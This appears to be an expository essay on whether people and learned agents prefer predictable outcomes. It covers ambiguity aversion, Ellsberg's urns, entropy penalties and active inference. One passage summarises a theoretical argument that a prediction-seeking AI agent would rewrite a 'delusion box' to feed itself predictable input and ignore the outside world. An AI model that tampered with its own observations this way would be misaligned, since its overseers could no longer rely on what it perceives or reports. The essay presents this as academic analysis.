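# Do people and learned agents prefer predictable outcomes, or only known odds? Theory and experimental tests

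## Risk, ambiguity and unpredictability

In decision theory, the study of choices with uncertain outcomes, economists distinguish risk from ambiguity. Under risk, the chooser knows the probability of each possible outcome but not which one will occur, as with a fair coin. Under ambiguity, the chooser is uncertain about the probabilities themselves, as with a coin of unknown bias. Many people choose a bet with known odds over a matched bet with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

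A different idea, found in active inference (a neuroscience theory of perception and action) and elsewhere, is that agents favour outcomes they can forecast. An agent with this predictability preference would choose the option whose outcome is easier to forecast when the options have equal expected payoffs and their odds are equally well known. A fair coin's odds are known exactly, but no two-outcome event is harder to predict, so an agent could like the coin for its known odds and dislike it for its unpredictability. The question of which preference an agent has, if either, applies to both people and learned agents, which are artificial systems whose choices result from training, such as reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

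As Machina and Siniscalchi explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), the economist Frank Knight in 1921 separated "risk", where one can deduce or count the probabilities, from "uncertainty", where there is no such basis. Writers often credit him with the distinction between risk and ambiguity, but his was slightly different, because he thought that people facing uncertainty still settle on a number and act on it. The best-known reason to doubt that they do came forty years later.

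### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a bet involving two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix whichever colour they name.

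Suppose someone who prefers the known urn, which is half red and half black, for bets on either color assigns probability p to drawing red from the unknown urn. A bet on black from the unknown urn then wins with probability 1 − p. Preferring the known urn for red requires p < ½, and preferring it for black requires 1 − p < ½, or p > ½, so no value of p fits both preferences. Someone who thinks the unknown urn is mostly red would consistently prefer it for red and the known urn for black, and someone with p = ½ would be indifferent between the urns for either color.

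Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers $100 to nothing and weighs the prizes by their probabilities must rank the bets by the chance of winning. This is true however the person feels about money, so caution with money cannot produce the pattern. The pattern could be explained if the experimenter stacked the urn after hearing which colour the person had named, but careful experimenters take steps to rule that out.

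Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice imply that a person acts as if assigning a single probability to each event and maximising expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability and added up). Ellsberg (1961) challenged this theory in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, arguing that no probabilities, even rough ones, fit these choices, and that the behaviour is nonetheless deliberate and orderly.

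Howard Raiffa thought avoiding the unknown urn was a mistake. He made his argument for a three-colour version of the bet, but it applies easily to two urns. A person can toss a fair coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If p is the chance of drawing red, the chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ whatever the urn contains. On this argument, nobody needs to give anything up to avoid the unknown urn, because a coin toss removes the ambiguity. K. R. W. Brewer answered in 1963 that this works only if the person may choose which side to bet on, and outside the laboratory people often can't. A homeowner can insure against a flood but can rarely bet on one. For describing how people behave, this dispute matters less than the data, on which Machina and Siniscalchi report broad agreement. Experimenters have found the aversion in students, actuaries,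 executives and trade union leaders, although Craig Fox and Amos Tversky showed that it shrinks a good deal when people price each bet separately instead of comparing them.

### Two models of ambiguity aversion

Suppose the stakes are smaller and a person can choose a sure $10, a *known bet* or an *unknown bet*. The known bet pays $20 if the person correctly guesses the colour of a ball drawn from the 50/50 urn, and $0 otherwise. The unknown bet offers the same prizes but uses the urn whose mix is undisclosed. If the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $20 is 1, the expected utility of a bet equals its chance of winning.

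Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, open with Ellsberg's urns and suggest that a person facing the unknown one "has too little information to form a prior", a prior being a probability assigned in advance of evidence. Such a person entertains a whole set C of candidate probabilities and judges every bet by the worst of them:

V(f) = min, over all p in C, of E[u(f) | p]

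where f is the bet, u is utility, and E[u(f) | p] is the bet's expected utility if p is the true probability of red. The known bet is worth ½. Let C for the unknown urn be every p from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on red is then worth 0.4, because the worst candidate is p = 0.4. A bet on black is worth 0.4 as well, because the worst candidate for that bet is p = 0.6. Both fall short of ½, and the contradiction disappears because the person evaluates the two colours with different probabilities. For somebody whose utility is proportional to money, the unknown bet is worth $8 and the known bet $10. If C runs all the way from 0 to 1, the unknown bet is worth nothing at all, which is hard to believe of anybody.

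Ellsberg had proposed something close to this. In his rule, a person has a best estimate of the probability, here ½, and a degree of confidence ρ in that estimate. The value of a bet is ρ times its expected utility under the estimate plus 1 − ρ times its expected utility in the worst case. With ρ = 0.8 and a worst case of 0, the unknown bet is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as under maxmin with the set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Machina and Siniscalchi treat the rule as a special case of maxmin for this reason.

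The maxmin formula is supported by a theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler. Savage-style theories assume an independence axiom, under which a person who prefers f to g still does when each is mixed with any third option h in the same proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, meaning that it pays the same in every state of the world. They add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two bets finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms hold if and only if the person chooses by the maxmin formula. A mixture can be better than either bet because it hedges. Half a bet on red and half a bet on black from the unknown urn give an even chance of winning for every p in C, so the worst case rises from 0.4 to ½. A maxmin chooser would therefore accept Raiffa's coin toss.

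A larger set C can reflect poorer information about the odds or a more cautious temperament, as Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) note in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, which links these models to machine learning. This is the models' weak point, because if a person values the unknown bet at $8, an experimenter can't tell from that value alone whether it reflects poor information or caution.

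Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, built their model to separate the two. The person holds a belief μ about which probability is the true one, works out the expected utility under each candidate, passes each result through an increasing function φ, and averages:

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ( E[u(f) | p] ), summed over the candidates p

The belief μ represents the ambiguity, and the curvature of φ represents the person's attitude to it. If φ is a straight line, only the average of the candidate winning chances matters. Under symmetric beliefs that average is ½, so the person is indifferent between the urns. If φ is concave (it rises ever more slowly), the person prefers a known winning chance to a spread of possible chances with the same average, much as a risk-averse person prefers a sure amount of money to a gamble with the same average.

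Let φ be the square root. The known bet has only one possible winning chance, 0.5, and scores √0.5 = 0.707. Suppose the person thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to be 25% red or 75% red. The unknown bet then scores ½√0.25 + ½√0.75 = 0.683 on either colour. Squaring this gives the known winning chance that would be equally attractive, about 0.467. If utility is proportional to money, the unknown bet is worth $9.33. Its value falls to $8.89 if the person thinks every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and to $5 if they think the urn is equally likely to be all red or all black. Only the belief differs between these three cases, since φ stays the same. Making φ more concave while keeping the belief fixed also lowers the value. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maxmin is the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion. With the 25%-or-75% belief, the value of the unknown bet falls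 towards $5, the worst case.

It is less clear whether choices alone can reveal μ and φ. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that they cannot when φ is a straight line, the simplest case, because all beliefs μ with the same average then produce the same choices. They add that urns are a favourable case because an experimenter can take bets on the composition and then open the urn, but φ may then measure only how differently the person treats risk from two sources. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave axioms for the model and studied the case where the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. Larry Epstein made a sharper criticism in 2010, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* argues in reply that his Ellsberg-style thought experiments leave the separation intact.

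In both maxmin and the smooth model, the unknown bet loses value because its chance of winning varies across the candidates. Neither formula includes how hard the ball's colour is to guess.

### Three ways to measure predictability

Measuring how predictable an option is requires the agent's overall forecast, the probability P(x) it gives to each outcome x after averaging over its beliefs about the odds. If its beliefs about the unknown urn are symmetric, the overall forecast is 50% red and 50% black, the same as for the known urn. Given this forecast, there are three natural measures of predictability.

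Outcome entropy is the average surprise of the outcome in bits, H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A guaranteed outcome has 0 bits of entropy, a fair coin flip has 1, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3. Expected absolute forecast error is the average distance between the outcome and the best single forecast of it, in the same units as the outcome, such as dollars. Best-guess accuracy is the probability that the most likely outcome occurs.

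The table applies them to the three running options and to three others with known odds. Every option has an expected payoff of $10.

| Option | Variance | Outcome entropy | Expected absolute error | Best-guess accuracy | Odds known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $10 | 0 | 0 bits | $0 | 100% | Yes |
| Known bet, $0 or $20 | 100 | 1 bit | $10 | 50% | Yes |
| Unknown bet, $0 or $20 | 100 | 1 bit | $10 | 50% | No |
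| Even chance of $5 or $15 | 25 | 1 bit | $5 | 50% | Yes |
| Seven equally likely prizes, $2.50 to $17.50 in steps of $2.50 | 25 | 2.81 bits | $4.29 | 14% | Yes |
| $10 half the time; $8, $9, $11 or $12 one time in eight each | 1.25 | 2 bits | $0.75 | 50% | Yes |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how widely payoffs spread. Entropy does not measure spread, because it depends only on the probabilities of the prizes and not on how far apart they are. The $5-or-$15 gamble has the same entropy as the known bet but a quarter of the variance. It has the same variance as the seven-prize gamble but about a third of the entropy. Expected absolute error also depends on distance, so it is closer to variance, and it can rank options in the opposite order from entropy. A forecaster is much less likely to name the right prize in the seven-prize gamble than in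 the $5-or-$15 gamble, but the forecast misses by less on average. Best-guess accuracy is the crudest of the measures, since it is the same for the known bet and the gamble in the last row, which has twice the entropy. A claim that agents like predictability is therefore incomplete without a specified measure.

None of the measures picks up ambiguity. The known and unknown bets have identical entries in every numerical column. One can go a little further, because a two-colour draw reaches its maximum entropy of 1 bit at even odds. An agent that leaned at all towards one colour in the unknown urn, 60% red for instance, would face an entropy of 0.97 bits and could guess right 60% of the time. So an agent that cared only about low outcome entropy would never strictly prefer the known 50/50 urn. It would be indifferent or lean the other way. Choosing the known urn in Ellsberg's bet is evidence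 of ambiguity aversion and no evidence at all of a predictability preference in this sense. (A maxmin chooser has no single overall forecast, and hence no single entropy, but the most unpredictable candidate in a symmetric set is still p = ½, at 1 bit.)

People can switch from avoiding ambiguity to preferring it even when the outcome is equally predictable. Ellsberg also imagined an urn with ten colours, in which a bet on one colour wins a tenth of the time if the mix is even. He suspected that many people would prefer the urn with an unknown mix here, hoping that their colour was common. Machina and Siniscalchi cite an experiment by Barbara Kahn and Rakesh Sarin in which people avoided ambiguity about a small chance of suffering a loss but welcomed it about a small chance of escaping one. With a symmetric forecast of one in ten, all these bets have the same outcome entropy, 0.47 bits, whether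 or not the odds are known.

Ambiguity changes what makes up the 1 bit of outcome entropy. Outcome entropy is the sum of residual noise, the entropy that would remain on average if one knew the true odds, and information gain, the amount by which seeing the outcome is expected to reduce uncertainty about the odds. For the known urn, all of the 1 bit is residual noise. If the unknown urn is either all red or all black, all of it is information gain, since a single ball reveals the rest. If every proportion is equally likely, residual noise is 0.72 bits and information gain is 0.28 bits. In active-inference papers, "ambiguity" means residual noise, so the known urn is the more ambiguous of the two, the reverse of the usage in economics.

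### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Psychologists also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which people attribute to missing information about something they see as knowable in principle, from aleatory uncertainty, which they attribute to chance. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) collects evidence that people make this distinction intuitively. In one study it describes, children aged four to six had to catch a block that would come through either an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most children put a tray under both doors if nobody had picked the block yet, but under only one if the experimenter had picked it and kept it hidden, as if there were now a fact to guess. Adults use phrases like "I am 80% sure" for epistemic uncertainty and "there is an 80% chance" for aleatory uncertainty.

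On this account, a draw from the known urn involves purely aleatory uncertainty, while a draw from the unknown urn mixes aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can also exist without ambiguity. If somebody has already drawn a ball from the 50/50 urn and is hiding it in a closed hand, the uncertainty is epistemic because the ball's colour is settled and the holder could look, but the odds are still known to be even. Fox and Ulkumen cite several studies in which people would rather guess or bet before such an event than after it. If so, people can dislike missing knowledge even when they fully know the odds, and an experiment that contrasts known with unknown urns will not show whether they object to the missing odds or to missing facts in general.

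Fox and Ulkumen measure aleatory uncertainty by entropy and epistemic uncertainty by asking people how knowledgeable they feel. The second measure is reasonable, but entropy computed from an overall forecast does not separate chance from ignorance. For someone who has never looked it up, the millionth digit of π has an outcome entropy of 3.3 bits, even though it is not random. Residual noise, the uncertainty that no further information could remove, corresponds better to chance and is zero for this digit.

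### The confound with risk aversion

Of the three running options, the known and unknown bets have the same prizes and, under symmetric beliefs, the same overall forecast. An agent that maximises expected utility with a single belief is therefore indifferent between them, whatever the shape of its utility function. A preference for the known bet must have another explanation, most obviously ambiguity aversion.

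The choice between the sure $10 and the known bet is much harder to interpret. Both have known odds, so ambiguity plays no part. The sure $10 is more predictable on every measure, but it also has less variance. An ordinary risk-averse person, who values each extra dollar a little less than the one before, will therefore take it even without caring about predictability. If utility is the square root of money, the known bet is worth only as much as a sure $5, so this person would still choose the certain payment if it were cut to $6. Standard theory already explains a preference for the sure $10, so observing one would not show that people have a taste for predictability.

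Equalising the variance helps but is not enough. The $5-or-$15 gamble and the seven-prize gamble have the same mean and variance but very different entropies. The person with square-root utility values them at $9.33 and $9.27. The six-cent difference favours the more predictable gamble and comes entirely from dislike of the $2.50 prize at the bottom of the other gamble's range. It is small enough that a strong preference for the $5-or-$15 gamble would be interesting, but a steeper utility function would widen it.

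A cleaner comparison holds the entire distribution of payoffs fixed and varies how predictable something other than money is. Two machines might, for example, each pay a sure $10 and print a symbol on the receipt. One always prints a star, which carries 0 bits of information, and the other prints one of eight symbols at random, which carries 3 bits. Because the payoffs are identical and the odds are known, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion both predict indifference between the machines. The comparison only works if the agent cares about forecasting the symbol, since a person who ignores the receipt would look exactly like a person with no predictability preference.

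## Theories on which agents seek predictability

Several theories hold that agents like predictability, but they imply different rankings of the same gambles. Some economists subtract a penalty for outcome entropy from expected utility, while one psychological model reduces the value of each reward by the surprise it causes. Computer scientists have described an agent whose only aim is to guess its next input. Active inference, which its supporters often summarise as surprise minimisation, is the most ambitious of these theories and the furthest from a simple taste for predictable outcomes. An active inference agent can prefer the less predictable of two gambles.

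### A penalty on entropy

The most direct way to give an agent a predictability preference is to charge it for entropy:

V = E[u] − w × H

where E[u] is expected utility, H is outcome entropy and w is the charge per bit. Duncan Luce and colleagues derived formulas of this family from axioms about how people rank gambles and how they value receiving two gambles together. *Utility of gambling I* (2008) covers events whose probabilities nobody has stated. *Utility of gambling II* (2008) covers known probabilities, for which the value of a gamble becomes a utility term plus a term in its entropy. The constant that multiplies the entropy can have either sign. A negative constant is the charge in the formula above, and a positive one describes somebody who enjoys not knowing how a gamble will turn out.

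Yang and Qiu, in *A measure of risk and a decision-making model* (2005), had already proposed a similar rule without deriving it from axioms. They measure the risk of an option as

R = λH − (1 − λ) × E[u] / M

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on entropy and M is the highest expected utility on offer. The person picks the option with the lowest R. Dividing by M has an odd consequence. Let λ be 0.1, and compare a sure $10 with a coin toss between $2 and $22 for somebody whose utility is proportional to money. The coin toss has the lower R, −0.80 against −0.75. Now add an option worth $100 on average. Differences in payoff count for less, and the sure $10 overtakes the coin toss although neither of them has changed. Fischer and Kleine, in *Remarks on "A measure of risk and a decision-making model"*, took up the rule's theoretical soundness, and *Fractional order entropy-based decision-making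 models under risk* (2025) criticises it for lacking generality and breaking some axioms about how people order gambles.

Entropy penalties are appealing partly because of the certainty effect, the extra weight people put on outcomes they regard as certain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people prefer a 90% chance of winning 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, yet prefer a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory cannot explain both choices, because dividing all the winning probabilities by 450 should not change which gamble is better. *Normalized Expected Utility-Entropy Measure of Risk* (2014) shows that an entropy penalty can. Expected payoffs are equal within each pair, so the penalty favors the gamble with lower entropy. That is the 3,000 gamble at the high probabilities (0.47 bits against 0.99) and the 6,000 gamble at the low ones (0.011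 bits against 0.021). These choices are only weak evidence for an entropy penalty, however, because theories in which people distort probabilities also explain them.

The penalty also has a serious defect, because entropy does not depend on how far apart the prizes are. At $1 per bit, an even chance of $10 or $10.01 is worth about $9, so the person would choose a sure $9.50 over a gamble that pays at least $10. *Normalized Expected Utility-Entropy Measure of Risk* raises a milder problem with two gambles that both pay 10 on average, one with six equally likely outcomes and one with two. An entropy penalty ranks the six-outcome gamble lower, but people may see the two as equally uncertain because, in each, all outcomes are equally likely. The paper proposes dividing entropy by its maximum for that number of outcomes. The $5-or-$15 gamble and the seven-prize gamble then both score 1, so the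 measure no longer treats seven equally likely prizes as harder to forecast than two.

A plain entropy penalty cannot explain why people usually choose the urn with known odds in Ellsberg's bet, because both bets have 1 bit of outcome entropy. *Utility of gambling II* accommodates this choice with a formula that covers gambles on events as well as gambles on probabilities. For events, the formula's extra term depends on the events themselves and need not equal the entropy of the forecast, so the two urns can have different values. The formula therefore allows for an attitude to ambiguity, but that attitude does not follow from disliking entropy.

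In *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* (2020), Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein derive both risk aversion and the usual Ellsberg choice from people's usual dislike of thinking about unanswered questions. They assume that people get utility from their beliefs as well as from prizes. Betting on a question makes its answer matter more, so the person thinks about it more. A bet on either urn raises the question of which colour will come out, but a bet on the unknown urn also raises the question of what the mix is. The person therefore prefers the known urn, even while giving red a probability of ½ in both.

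This theory counts uncertainties that an entropy penalty does not, such as uncertainty about the mix of balls. If every mix of 100 balls is equally likely, that uncertainty is log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits, most of which is not reflected in the colour of one ball. The theory therefore predicts that people will dislike a two-stage lottery with known odds more than a one-stage lottery with the same chances of each prize. It allows for exceptions because some questions are pleasant to think about, such as whether a favourite basketball player will make a free throw. In one experiment by Golman and colleagues, people wagered more on even bets about hometown baseball players getting hits than on even bets about them striking out.

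### Surprise as a deduction from reward

Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, work with forecast error instead of entropy. A standard reinforcement-learning model keeps a running estimate Q of what each option pays and corrects it after every outcome. In their version, the agent first deducts a charge for surprise from the reward r:

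S = r − d × |r − Q|

It then moves Q part of the way towards S. The parameter d sets how much value an outcome loses for being surprising. Only the size of the error matters, so an unexpectedly good outcome loses value as well. Part of the motivation comes from studies in which people tensed the muscles used in frowning just after surprising information, and in which rhesus monkeys hesitated over food that was better than they expected.

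For the known bet, which pays $0 or $20, the estimate settles around Q = $5 when d = 0.5. A win is then worth 20 − 0.5 × 15 = $12.50 and a loss is worth 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −$2.50, which again average to $5. A sure $10 causes no surprise once the agent has learned to expect it, so it is still worth the full $10. The agent therefore looks risk-averse, and in the simulations it chose the sure option more often as d rose. The model also fitted two sets of human choices better than the competing models did.

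The table compares this model with an entropy penalty, using gambles that all pay $10 on average and an agent whose utility is proportional to money.

| Option | Value with an entropy penalty of $1 per bit | Surprise-sensitive value, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $10 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Known bet, $0 or $20 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Even chance of $5 or $15 | $9.00 | $7.50 |
| Seven equally likely prizes, $2.50 to $17.50 | $7.19 | $7.69 |
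| $10 half the time; $8, $9, $11 or $12 one time in eight each | $8.00 | $9.50 |

With the entropy penalty, the agent prefers an even chance of $0 or $20 to a gamble whose prizes are all within $2 of $10, a preference that seems unlikely in a person. The surprise-sensitive agent more plausibly prefers the gamble with prizes near $10. The models also disagree about the $5-or-$15 gamble and the seven-prize gamble. The surprise-sensitive agent narrowly prefers the seven prizes because its forecasts miss by less on average, and does so until d exceeds two-thirds.

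The model does not represent whether the agent knows the odds. An agent that starts with the same estimate for both of Ellsberg's urns expects the same surprise from each and is indifferent. Experience can create a preference, because the agent's estimate of an option it rarely tries stays poor, so that option's outcomes surprise it more and lose more value. Sumiya and Katahira found this effect in a simulation with two options that paid 1 and 0.3, each with a 90% chance. Their agent chose the better option more often than a standard learner did, and they attributed the difference to the agent's poor estimate of the neglected option. An experimenter could easily mistake this preference for a dislike of unknown odds.

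### An agent that wants only to predict

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) removes the external reward. Its prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when it correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise, and it acts to maximise the number of correct predictions over a fixed number of future steps. It weighs all the computer programs that could be generating its inputs and predicts the input it finds most likely. No real computer could do this, so the agent is a theoretical ideal. Because it maximises best-guess accuracy, it would choose a sure $10 over the known bet, but it would be indifferent between a sure $10 and a sure $0.

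Ring and Orseau then give the agent a "delusion box", a program between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can rewrite. They argue that the prediction-seeking agent will set the box to produce a predictable sequence and will stop observing anything else. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the agent's candidate models of the world, by weight, so the agent needs more errors to single out an improbable candidate. The candidates that contain a delusion box have more combined weight than the true world, which is only one of them, so the agent learns that it has a box before it learns how the world outside works. Once it knows about the box, observing the outside world can only cause prediction errors.

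They contrast this agent with a knowledge-seeking one, which tries to rule out as many candidate programs as possible. It looks for inputs it cannot predict and has little use for the box, since it would learn nothing about the world from a constant signal. Every unpredicted input is informative in this setting because the candidate programs are deterministic, whereas a fair coin's unpredictability is all residual noise.

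If the environment can also damage the agent's code, the prediction-seeking agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It must learn about the world to avoid threats, but it makes prediction errors while learning. Researchers have since trained reinforcement-learning agents with a reward for low surprise, which makes some of this testable.

Whether a prediction-seeking agent prefers one of Ellsberg's urns depends on how many draws it watches. On a single draw, it guesses correctly half the time from either urn. If it watches many draws, with each ball returned to the urn, its accuracy on the known urn stays at 50%. On the unknown urn, if every mix is equally likely, its second guess is right two-thirds of the time, and its long-run accuracy averages 75% because it learns which colour is more common. A patient prediction-seeker therefore prefers the unknown urn, as does an agent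 that minimises outcome entropy over many draws.

### Expected free energy

Surprise has a technical meaning in active inference that is easy to misread. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines the surprise of an outcome o as −log p(o), where p is the probability of the outcome in the agent's own model. That model gives higher probabilities to the outcomes the agent prefers, so a surprising outcome is an unwanted one, whether or not the agent saw it coming. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (Hartwig and Peters, 2021) gives the example of a fish, for which being out of the water is surprising. In this sense, landing on the deck of a boat would be very surprising even for a fish that knew for certain it was about to happen.

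When planning, the agent has to judge outcomes it has not yet seen, and it does so by minimising expected free energy, G. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, start from two probability models. P is what the agent forecasts if it takes an action, and C is what it prefers. Both cover hidden states s, which the agent cannot observe directly, and outcomes o, which it can:

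G = E[ log P(s) − log C(s, o) ]

where E averages over the forecast. The two models agree about how states produce outcomes, so C(s, o) = C(s) × P(o | s). Substituting this gives

G = E[ log P(s) − log C(s) ] + E[ −log P(o | s) ]

The average of log P(s) − log C(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast distribution of states from the preferred one. It measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. The average of −log P(o | s) is residual noise, the uncertainty about o that remains when the hidden state s is known. The hidden state here corresponds to the true odds.

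In a bet, however, people usually have preferences about winning and not about hidden facts such as the mix of an urn, so it is more natural to score outcomes. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues also give a lower bound on G that does this:

G = −E[ log C(o) ] − information gain

Outcome entropy H(o) is residual noise plus information gain, so subtracting information gain is the same as subtracting H(o) and adding residual noise:

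G = { −E[ log C(o) ] − H(o) } + residual noise

The part in braces is the divergence of the forecast outcomes from the preferred outcomes. Expected free energy again splits into divergence plus residual noise. (Active-inference papers call the divergence "risk", which is not what economists mean by the word.)

The minus sign in front of H(o) explains how surprise minimisation can favour variety. If the possible outcomes are equally well liked on average, a more varied forecast has a smaller divergence, because C is a distribution for the agent to match and not a single target. Suppose that somebody's preferred distribution is half soup and half salad. A guaranteed soup is 1 bit away from this distribution, while a coin toss between soup and salad matches it exactly. Hartwig and Peters describe the effect as leaving many options open. (They print a plus sign in front of the entropy, but their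 own definition of the divergence implies a minus, and so does their conclusion.)

Residual noise can cancel this effect. When the agent knows the odds, all outcome entropy is residual noise, and G reduces to −E[log C(o)]. The agent then maximises expected utility, with log C(o) as its utility, and is neutral about predictability. For example, G is 1 bit for both the guaranteed soup and the coin toss.

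The result changes if the modeller treats the dish as a state that the agent observes directly. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines expected free energy for that case as the divergence alone. No noise term cancels the entropy, so the agent prefers the coin toss. Experimenters have tested this kind of prediction with lotteries over snacks. The taste for variety matters less as preferences become sharper. If the preferred distribution contains only the outcomes with the highest reward, minimising the divergence maximises reward.

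Active inference can also produce a real preference for predictability. Of the two $10 machines described earlier, one always prints a star and the other prints one of eight random symbols. If the hidden state is which machine is running, and the agent likes both machines equally, the divergence over states is the same for both. But the residual noise is 0 bits for the star machine and 3 bits for the other, so the agent chooses the star machine. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues liken this avoidance of noise to looking for lost keys under the streetlight, where it is at least possible to see them. If the agent instead has preferences over symbols and likes all eight equally, the machines tie. If the symbol is a directly observed state, the agent prefers the random machine. The agent's choice therefore depends on what the modeller counts as a state, even though the payoffs and odds are the same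 in all three cases.

### The Ellsberg urns as a problem in active inference

For the urns, suppose the hidden state is the mix of colours, with every proportion of red from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent bets on a colour, sees one ball, and cares only about winning or losing. The divergence is calculated over outcomes, and the agent's preferred distribution is to win 90% of the time.

The unknown urn's 0.72 bits of residual noise come from averaging the entropy of a draw over every possible proportion p of red balls:

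∫₀¹ [ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ] dp = 1 / (2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits

Both urns give an even chance of winning, so their divergence from the preferred outcomes is the same.

| Quantity, in bits | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Residual noise | 1 | 0.72 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.28 |
| Divergence from preferred outcomes | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expected free energy | 1.74 | 1.46 |

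The active-inference agent prefers the unknown urn, whereas an entropy minimiser is indifferent and people usually choose the known urn. The agent prefers it because drawing from it gives information about the mix, even though the agent will never bet on that urn again. If the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to 2^−G, it picks the unknown urn about 55% of the time. The known urn would have to win 59% of the time to be equally attractive.

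The size of the effect depends on what the agent believes about the mix. In an urn of 100 balls with all 101 mixes equally likely, the information gain is 0.29 bits. It is 0.19 bits if the urn is either 25% or 75% red. If the agent thinks somebody chose each ball's colour by tossing a coin, it is almost certain that the mix is close to even, and the gain falls to 0.007 bits. Wider uncertainty about the mix thus makes the unknown urn more attractive to this agent, whereas in the smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues it makes the unknown bet less valuable to an ambiguity-averse person.

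Other ways of setting up the problem give other answers. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses a formula with a separate term for learning the parameters of the agent's model. If the mix is such a parameter, the unknown urn's penalty is 0.72 bits of noise minus 0.28 bits of information gain, or 0.44 bits. The known urn's penalty is 1 bit, so the unknown urn's advantage doubles. If the modeller treats the colour of the ball as a directly observed state, the urns tie.

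Scoring the divergence over hidden states requires the agent to have preferences about the urn's mix. An agent that strongly prefers evenly mixed urns would choose the urn whose mix is known. This reproduces the choice people make, but it comes close to assuming the ambiguity aversion that the model should explain.

### The dark-room dispute

Critics ask why agents that minimise surprise don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected happens in one. An agent that cared only about low entropy would stay. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses its delusion box to make its own observations predictable.

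Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, answered the objection with Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). They argued that surprise depends on an agent's model, so only a creature adapted to dark rooms would want to stay in one. The sensory input in a dark room has low entropy, but an animal that evolved to expect light, food and company will find the room surprising and leave.

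The formula for G bears this out, since the agent's preferences determine whether it stays in the dark room and predictability contributes nothing. Suppose that an agent's preferred distribution gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among eight outdoor scenes. G is −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits for staying in the room and 3.0 bits for a walk on which all eight scenes are equally likely. The agent minimizes G, so it goes for the walk, although the walk has 3 bits of outcome entropy and the room has none. If the preferred probability of darkness is 50% instead, G is 1 bit for the room and 4 bits for the walk, so the agent stays in.

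Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone reopened the argument in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They worried that a theorist can give the same reply about any behaviour. When people leave the room, the theorist says that those people predicted leaving. The theorist could have said that they predicted staying if they had stayed, so this kind of "prediction" looks like a desire.

Two groups replied in the same year. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, defended the idea that people hold optimistic predictions about themselves and act to make them true. Anil Seth and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argued that an agent that minimises expected free energy seeks information gain, meaning observations that will reduce its uncertainty, and that a dark room offers very few of these. Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that people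 often forecast bad outcomes and then try to prevent them, so the theory has to distinguish the predictions that guide action from ordinary forecasts.

The appeal to information gain is the stronger reply, because it follows from the agent's beliefs and needs no special preference for leaving dark rooms. But someone who already knows the odds of all eight scenes on the walk learns nothing about those odds by going, and will leave the room only if the preferred distribution, C, favours the scenes. To test the theory, an experimenter would have to measure C separately, for example by asking people how much they like each outcome, and then use it to predict their choices among gambles. Otherwise, a modeller can adjust C to fit a choice of either the predictable or the unpredictable option.

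### Predictions of each theory

The table gives each theory's prediction for four choices. We assume that utility is proportional to money, and that log C is too in the active-inference models that score outcomes. We also assume that the agent has no favourite symbol and that its beliefs about the unknown urn are symmetric.

| Theory | Sure $10 or known bet | $5-or-$15 gamble or seven prizes | Star or random symbol | Known or unknown urn |
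|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion (maxmin or smooth model) | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Known |
| Entropy penalty | Sure $10 | $5-or-$15 | Star, if the symbol counts as part of the outcome | Indifferent |
| Information gaps | Sure $10 | No firm prediction | Star, but weakly, as no money depends on it | Known |
| Surprise-sensitive utility | Sure $10 | Seven prizes, if d is below two-thirds | Indifferent | Indifferent |
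| Prediction-seeking agent | Sure $10 | $5-or-$15 | Star | Indifferent for one draw, unknown for many |
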